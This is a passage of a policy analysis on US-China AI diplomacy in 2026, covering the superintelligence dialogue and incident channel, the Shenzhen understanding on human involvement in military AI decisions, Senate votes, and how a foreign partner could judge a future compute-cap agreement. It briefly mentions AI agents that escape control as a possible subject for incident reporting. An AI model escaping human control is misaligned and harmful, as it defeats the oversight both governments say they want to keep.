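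The two delegations were poorly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks did not continue after Trump took office, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how Biden's government had staffed them. The dialogue stopped without the officials who ran it, so Trump did not have to withdraw from anything.

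In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the following week (South China Morning Post, 2026). The Associated Press found in mid-September that little had happened since. When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced the dialogue again and added a channel for reporting incidents.

The United States and China did not publish a joint text. The White House published the American version as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reproduces. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

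| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |

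Apart from the name of the technology, the sentences on AI are almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. The texts differ more on other subjects. The White House version says Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese version says Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The American text also records Trump's call for three-way arms control talks, which the Chinese text omits. Agreement on the dialogue and the channel is therefore fairly well documented, even without a common signed text.

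The difference in terminology could still matter. If "super intelligence" came to mean only the most advanced systems, the two governments might disagree about whether the channel covered an accident with an ordinary one. Trump's order of 29 September gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, so the American meaning was not settled when the governments made the agreement.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. The American side had earlier proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, suggested the talks could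 cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These examples indicate what American officials want from the talks, but they do not oblige either government to report such an event.

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it an important pathway for governing AI worldwide and wanted the United Nations to have the central role. Kratsios said such talks must not "drift toward global governance". Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

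On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had said the date probably referred to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Neither government is known to have published an outcome from a separate meeting of officials or announced that the incident channel is working.

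### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In the same interview, Bessent gave two narrower versions: that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. A military could comply with the second of these by having a general order an attack and then letting machines choose every target. The broadest version would prohibit that, and might also prohibit the guns on American warships that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order.

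The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted by Rediff (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's description but does not confirm a rule for military decisions. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". The White House had not answered a request for more detail when the Epoch Times published *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

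A spoken promise can bind a state under international law if the speaker intends to create an obligation. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. Nothing Bessent described suggests that Trump or Xi intended to bind their countries, so the understanding is best treated as a poorly documented political commitment.

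According to Bessent, the Shenzhen understanding widens the 2024 statement to cover conventional warfare as well as nuclear weapons. It also seems to set a lower standard, because a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who approves each machine recommendation within seconds, for example, might have little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

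There is no sign that the new understanding replaces the old one. Neither government has said that the Lima statement no longer applies, and a nuclear attack would count as a major military action under any interpretation. Trump and Xi did not repeat the Lima wording in the nuclear declaration they issued with Putin that day. China can still quote its own 2024 account of the Lima meeting, but for Shenzhen it would have to rely on an American official's television interview.

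American military plans also make the broadest reading hard to believe. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. If the Trump administration meant to put a person in every military decision, it would have to explain how these systems would work, and it has not done so publicly. The new command does not itself breach a rule on human involvement, since people could still approve its operations.

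Trump's position on AI rules changed between the two summits. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails, but after Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". On 16 November his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, and Bessent insisted that the race for AI supremacy would continue. Foreign governments should read the understanding as a possible limit on military use between two countries still competing over the technology itself.

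### Congress

On 23 September 2026, the day before the Washington summit, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump about AI. The letter called for a formal agreement with China, according to *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. The senators wanted the talks to cover how companies develop and test advanced models, how governments oversee them, and how humans keep control of autonomous systems. They also wanted technical ways to check that both sides complied.

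The summit fell well short of this. The September statements set up talks and a way to report incidents, but included no testing standards or verification. The passages of the letter that Cantwell published do not specify whether an agreement should be a treaty. Seventeen senators are far fewer than the 67 a treaty would need, though others might support an agreement once they had seen its terms.

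Senators do not divide neatly by party on AI talks with China. After the Beijing summit in May, Semafor interviewed three of them:

- James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks because he wanted "some kind of international agreement" on the limits of the technology.
- Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted more detail.
- Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and feared that talks would lead to theft of American technology.

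Lankford warned that the next president could drop an Iran deal made without Congress. The same is true of an AI agreement made without Congress, though he did not make that point to Semafor.

Other Republicans oppose an agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said in September that China had already refused to slow its development of the most advanced systems. He argued that the comparison with Cold War arms control fails because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right that the United States could not verify Chinese compliance, even senators who want an agreement would have reason to reject a treaty that restricted American companies. The September dialogue contains no restrictions, so it requires no verification.

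Some members of Congress want domestic law instead. In June 2026 Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgement and accountability when the armed forces use AI. Neither has passed. In November Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, went further and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

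No AI treaty is known to be before the Senate. The Democrats' victory in the November elections will let them hold hearings and schedule votes from January 2027, but they cannot vote on a treaty until a president submits one. Trump has given no public sign that he plans to submit either the Council of Europe convention or his understandings with Xi.

### What a successor could end alone

Trump or a later president could abandon all five commitments without asking Congress. To abandon the Council of Europe convention, the president would notify the organisation that the United States did not intend to become a party, as George W. Bush did with the International Criminal Court. A president could also leave the convention unratified without giving notice.

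The understandings with China would take even less to abandon. A president could stop sending officials to the dialogue or decline to use the incident channel. A new administration could also let either lapse by not replacing the people responsible for it, as happened after Geneva. A president might only need to adopt a narrower version of what Bessent said to abandon the Shenzhen understanding.

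Congress could make parts of these policies harder to reverse. A law based on a bill like Kelly's could require human judgement in American military decisions whether or not China did the same. A president would then need a new statute to remove the requirement, although Congress would still have to check whether the armed forces were obeying it. Congress could also fund the dialogue and require regular reports on it, but it could not make a president negotiate seriously.

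Some of these commitments are more likely to fail than others. Human control over nuclear weapons suits a president's own interests, since the alternative is to give up personal authority over the most serious decision in the job. Presidents of both parties have also agreed to talk to China about AI, but Biden's dialogue lapsed, and Trump agreed to a similar one only sixteen months after returning to office. A gap that long would be dangerous for an incident channel, because a serious accident might happen while nobody was responsible for responding.

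## How a partner could judge a future American commitment on AI

Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China agree to cap the largest AI training runs and to admit each other's inspectors to big data centres. A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Neither government is known to be negotiating such an agreement, but a foreign ministry could already estimate how far it would be able to rely on an American signature.

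Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, have drafted a strict AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, were trained with four to five times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A real agreement might set a much higher cap, but the president would still have to make American companies obey it.

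### Binding private companies

New START limited weapons that the American government owned, so a president could carry it out by giving orders to the armed forces. Private companies train the most advanced AI models, mostly in data centres they own or rent, and the president has no general power to tell them what to compute. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize private steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not authorised it. A president who ordered a company to stop a training run to keep a promise to China, without authorisation from Congress, would risk a similar ruling.

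Existing statutes give a president some related powers. Scher and colleagues list several that could help contain dangerous research:

- Export control law requires an American company to get a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States.
- The arms export regulations cover military technology and some civilian technology. Until 1996 the government used them to restrict encryption.
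- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use an invention described in a patent application.
- The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear information secret by default, even if a private company produced it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

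These laws mostly control who receives information or technology, and Congress wrote none of them to limit how much computation a company performs for itself in its own American data centre. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used another statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A power to demand reports is much weaker than a power to prohibit, and critics doubted that the act allowed even the reporting rule.

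Export control law could also obstruct the agreement. A company that let Chinese inspectors see controlled technology in its American data centre would legally be exporting it to them. The government would have to grant licences or write an exception before the first visit.

Congress would therefore need to pass a statute that set the cap, punished companies for exceeding it, gave inspectors a right of entry and paid for enforcement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would similarly require each member to enact or amend laws as needed to penalize violations of its ban on dangerous research. A president who ratified such a text before Congress acted could put the United States in breach from the first day. American governments usually avoid this by waiting for the statute before they ratify. Clinton did not wait in 1997, and American chemical plants stayed closed to international inspectors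 for three years. A partner can insist that the agreement take effect only after Congress passes the statute.

Inspectors would also need a way to enter private buildings within the constitutional limits on searches, which neither a treaty nor a statute can remove. Courts have allowed warrantless inspections in closely regulated trades such as firearms dealing, but have kept that exception narrow. Congress could try to bring large data centres under this exception by licensing them. Companies would probably challenge the law, and a partner should expect Congress to add national security exemptions, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

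### The votes in the next Senate

Democrats and two allied independents will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, and Republicans 44. Alaska certified the last Democratic gain on 23 November (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). A united Democratic caucus would need 4 Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to reach 67 votes (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). But Donald Trump would make any agreement before January 2029, so it is more useful to start the count with the 44 Republicans.

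| Votes needed if all 100 senators vote | Republicans needed if all 56 in the Democratic caucus agree | Members of the Democratic caucus needed if all 44 Republicans agree |
|---|---|---|
| 67, for a treaty | 11 | 23 |
| 60, for a statute facing a filibuster | 4 | 16 |
| 51, for a statute if the Senate abolished the filibuster | None | 7, or 6 with the vice president's casting vote |

A treaty would need one more vote from the Democratic caucus for each Republican who refused to support it. If ten refused, it would need 33. The obvious senators to approach first would be the 17 who urged Trump in September 2026 to seek AI guardrails with China. The House of Representatives should be less of an obstacle, since Democrats will hold 259 of its 435 seats, according to an NBC News estimate that Stevenson cites.

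The 60-vote threshold for ending a filibuster could change during the next Congress. The Senate made the filibuster rule and can change it by a simple majority, as Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has not committed either way, but he indicated after his re-election on 1 December that his colleagues would soon debate changes, according to Shutt and Figueroa's *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*. The Constitution sets the two-thirds threshold for treaties, so the Senate cannot lower it.

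Ending the filibuster would make a statute easier to pass, but a later majority could then repeal it with 51 votes, so a partner would have less reason to expect it to last. Democrats can already pass some measures on taxes and spending with 51 votes through a procedure called reconciliation. They could perhaps use it to fund inspectors, but its strict limits would almost certainly exclude a cap on training runs.

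### One agreement, four routes

The four legal forms would give China very different things, even if the text on training runs and inspections were identical.

| Route | Approval needed | Likely time after signature | Who could end it | Enforceable against companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators, and in practice a statute too | Ten months for New START. The statute could take longer | The president, under the withdrawal clause | Only as far as the statute provides |
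| Congressional-executive agreement | 60 senators, a House majority and the president | Fourteen months for the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA | The president could probably end the international promise. Only Congress could repeal the cap | Yes, if the statute sets the cap and penalties |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Days or weeks | Any president | Only under existing statutes, which probably do not allow a cap |
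| Political commitment | The president | None | Any president, without notice | No more than a sole executive agreement |

The treaty route would be the hardest, because it would require 67 senators to approve the agreement and then 60 senators and the House to pass the statute that made companies comply. The statute would be necessary because, on the usual view, a treaty cannot create crimes without an act of Congress. A congressional-executive agreement would need only the votes for a statute, which could both approve the text and impose the cap.

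Senators might still insist on a treaty. US law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for militarily significant limits on American forces and armaments, but it is unclear whether that covers a commercial AI model. If the cap also applied to the Pentagon's own projects, the case for applying the law would be much stronger, and a sole executive agreement would be hard to defend in court. But because the law also accepts authorisation by statute, it is no reason to prefer a treaty, which needs 67 Senate votes, to a statute, which needs 60.

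Congress could shorten the process by agreeing in advance to vote on the finished text without amendments or a filibuster, as it has often done for trade agreements. It would first have to pass a law setting up that procedure, and the law would itself be subject to a filibuster. The date of signing matters in either case. If the two presidents signed in late 2027, ten months of work in the Senate would end in the last weeks of the 2028 presidential campaign.

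A political commitment would be far quicker, and a president could ask the leading companies to promise to observe it. It would not cover any company that refused, and new managers could go back on a company's promise. It could still be worth having as a first stage. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their full agreement does not exist, and propose starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. A partner should use such a stage to learn how the Americans behave, and give up little in return.

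### Making withdrawal harder

The 2023 law on NATO withdrawal is the strongest attempt so far to keep a president from leaving a treaty. A president who wants to withdraw needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress, and must give congressional committees 180 days' notice. The law also forbids officials to spend money on a withdrawal. Congress could write the same terms into a statute on AI.

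It is uncertain whether such terms would hold. In 2020, when the first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, the Justice Department argued that Congress could not even impose a notice period, because the president alone could decide to withdraw. Defenders of the NATO law reply that Congress has its own powers over defence and spending, and that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against a statute.

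The courts might also refuse to decide. A statute would answer Lewis Powell's objection in the Taiwan case, which was that Congress had not confronted the president. In 2012, in a dispute about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, the Supreme Court held that judges could resolve a conflict between a statute and the president's power over foreign policy. When that dispute returned in 2015, the president won, because the Court found that he alone could recognise foreign governments. Nobody knows whether the Court would treat withdrawal from a treaty in the same way. Somebody with a right to sue would also have to bring the case, and a foreign government probably could not.

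The president would also have to sign any such restriction, or Congress would have to override his veto. By Stevenson's count, an override would take every Democrat, 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican members of the House. Biden had no wish to leave NATO, and he signed the restriction on leaving it as part of a large defence bill. Congress would similarly do best to restrict withdrawal from an AI agreement in the statute that approves it, when the president wants the bill to pass.

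For an agreement on private companies, Congress could more safely make the cap ordinary law that stayed in force whether or not the president left the agreement, because its power to regulate business inside the United States is well established. A hostile president could then expel the Chinese inspectors but could not lawfully permit larger training runs until Congress repealed the cap. Congress might hesitate to bind American companies after China was free to race ahead, so it could make the cap end automatically if a specified body found that China had broken the cap.

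A president might decline to enforce a statute, however. In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he renewed that instruction several times. The law had passed with large majorities from both parties, but members of Congress did little to make him comply. An AI statute would be more reliable if it let parties other than the attorney general sue to enforce it, such as rival companies that had obeyed the cap.

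Consulting senators before signature would make the agreement harder to reject and perhaps harder to abandon. While negotiators could still change the text, the partner could ask the president to get written conditions from the senators whose votes he needed, including at least 16 Democrats for a statute or 23 for a treaty. A government that prefers to deal with one person might not welcome this. But senators are more likely to object to a breach of terms they helped to write, and the partner would learn early if the senators' conditions were unacceptable.

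### Notice and concessions

A president's power to withdraw from an agreement is less dangerous to the partner if he has to give notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar cap on computation, signed by China and the NATO countries. He would let a member withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required six months' notice, and New START required three. Finke reports that about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required more than four months.

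He bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly starts building a huge data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could be free to respond by the time it finished. This protects a member with a good reason to leave. But if the United States left, the remaining partner would face American companies that already own huge data centres and could begin a prohibited run the day the notice expired. China would want enough time to prepare its own companies or bargain with a president who was having second thoughts, and it might reasonably ask for a year.

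Longer notice has worked in a limited way before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted the size and number of warships, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. The delay gave the other navies time to plan but did not stop the arms race that followed.

A notice clause is useless against a president who ignores it, so a partner should also prefer concessions it can reverse. Under the nuclear deal, Iran permanently disabled a reactor core by filling it with concrete, but it only removed its surplus centrifuges and could later reinstall them. China could similarly pause its largest training runs and resume them within days. Destroying advanced chips would be a much bigger risk, since other countries control much of the equipment for making new ones. It would make sense for China to wait to do that until the American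 statute had survived a change of president.

### Finding out early

An American breach could take several forms. A company might exceed the cap in secret, the government might quietly stop enforcing it, or a president might declare it void. The last would be obvious, but the partner would need inspectors or intelligence to discover the others.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares how earlier agreements checked compliance. Under START, inspectors from the other country stayed at certain sites around the clock and could examine every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. New START relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and it took defectors to expose a secret Soviet programme.

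Permanent inspectors suit data centres better than occasional ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can report how a chip is being used. China would also know the same day if guards turned resident inspectors away. By contrast, when Russia refused to resume New START inspections in 2022, the United States had already gone more than two years without one.

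The 2025 draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. The governing council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. If consensus has its usual meaning, either country could veto an inspection of itself, which is a serious weakness for a partner of the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection. The draft partly compensates by requiring its technical staff to give both governments all their data, and by protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum.

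American companies would probably resist inspectors who might learn how their models work. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly out of concern for companies' confidential information. Negotiators could let inspectors count chips and measure their use but not examine the models. A partner that accepted these limits would have to check that inspectors could still detect a training run over the cap.

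Shlomit Wagman, the former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that an agreement of this kind does not require trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which steps developers must then slow or pause. Cheating would have to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences severe enough, that each side preferred to comply. This is sound advice about secret cheating, but it is less helpful against an elected president who announces that he is leaving the agreement and accepts the consequences.

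### Whether a short agreement would be enough

A promise lasting a few years might be enough if AI changes so fast that a longer one would be of no use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap two years into the agreement would produce a model that would have needed 9 times as much computation at the start, and a run four years in would produce one that would have needed 81 times as much. The negotiators would have to revise the cap well within one presidency or restrict research as well as computation, as the 2025 draft does.

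Finke also recommends a short first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on them by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. He expects governments to prefer an agreement they can leave, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. His organisation would be attempting something new, since none of the eight sets of earlier arrangements he surveyed specified when members had achieved their aim and could end the agreement.

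Any five-year agreement would include at least one presidential inauguration, so a five-year term would not avoid the American problem. An agreement that took effect in mid-2028 would run through two, in January 2029 and January 2033, and Trump cannot be president after the first. A three-year agreement that took effect in the spring of 2029 would begin and end under the same president, if he or she served a full term. For a short agreement, the starting date may matter more than the legal form.

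Finke acknowledges another drawback of short agreements. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the last year preparing for much larger training runs, and companies would know when to lobby against renewal. Even a brief lapse could do lasting harm, because a government cannot undo a capability once a company has trained a model that has it. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies could nearly double that lead if they resumed unrestricted work for six months while China kept to the cap.

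The case for a short agreement depends on its purpose. A three-year agreement would last long enough to test inspection methods and learn whether each government made its companies obey. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, and they think this could take decades. Short agreements would serve that aim only if they were renewed repeatedly, including under new presidents.

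### An illustrative calculation

A partner can make its assumptions explicit with a simple model. Let *q* be the chance that each new president abandons the commitment, and suppose nothing else can end it. The chance that the commitment survives *n* changes of president is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The values of *q* below are illustrative, because nobody has measured *q* for an AI agreement.

| Chance of reversal at each change | Survives one change | Survives two | Survives three |
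|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

The model uses the same chance of reversal for every change of president, although a successor from the same party is less likely to reverse the policy. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent when the same party keeps the presidency and 50 per cent when it loses, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The average chance of reversal is then 27.5 per cent, and the commitment has a 38 per cent chance of surviving three changes of president. Winning support from the other party would lower the 50 per cent figure, which would help far more than lowering the 5 per cent figure.

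It also matters whether every agreement faces the same risk. An average risk of 25 per cent could mean that half of all agreements are safe and the other half have a 50 per cent chance of ending at each change of party. In that case 56 per cent would survive three changes, compared with 42 per cent if every agreement faced the same 25 per cent risk. An agreement that had outlasted one hostile president would probably be one of the safe ones. A partner therefore has a reason to hold back its least reversible concessions until after the first change of party.

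### Questions to ask before relying on the promise

A government considering the agreement could put these questions to its own lawyers and diplomats as well as to Washington:

1. Has Congress passed a law that binds American companies to the cap, and does the agreement wait for that law before it takes effect?
2. How many senators from the party that does not hold the presidency voted for it?
3. Have the likely candidates at the next presidential election promised to leave?
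4. If a president withdrew, would the cap remain in American law, and who could go to court if officials stopped enforcing it?
5. How many changes of president will occur before the agreement expires?
6. How soon after giving notice could an American company start a run above the cap, and is that long enough to prepare a response?
7. Would inspectors detect a breach within days, and could the American government block them?
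8. Which of the partner's own concessions could it reverse, and how quickly?
9. If the agreement ended the day after the next inauguration, would the partner still be better off for having signed it?
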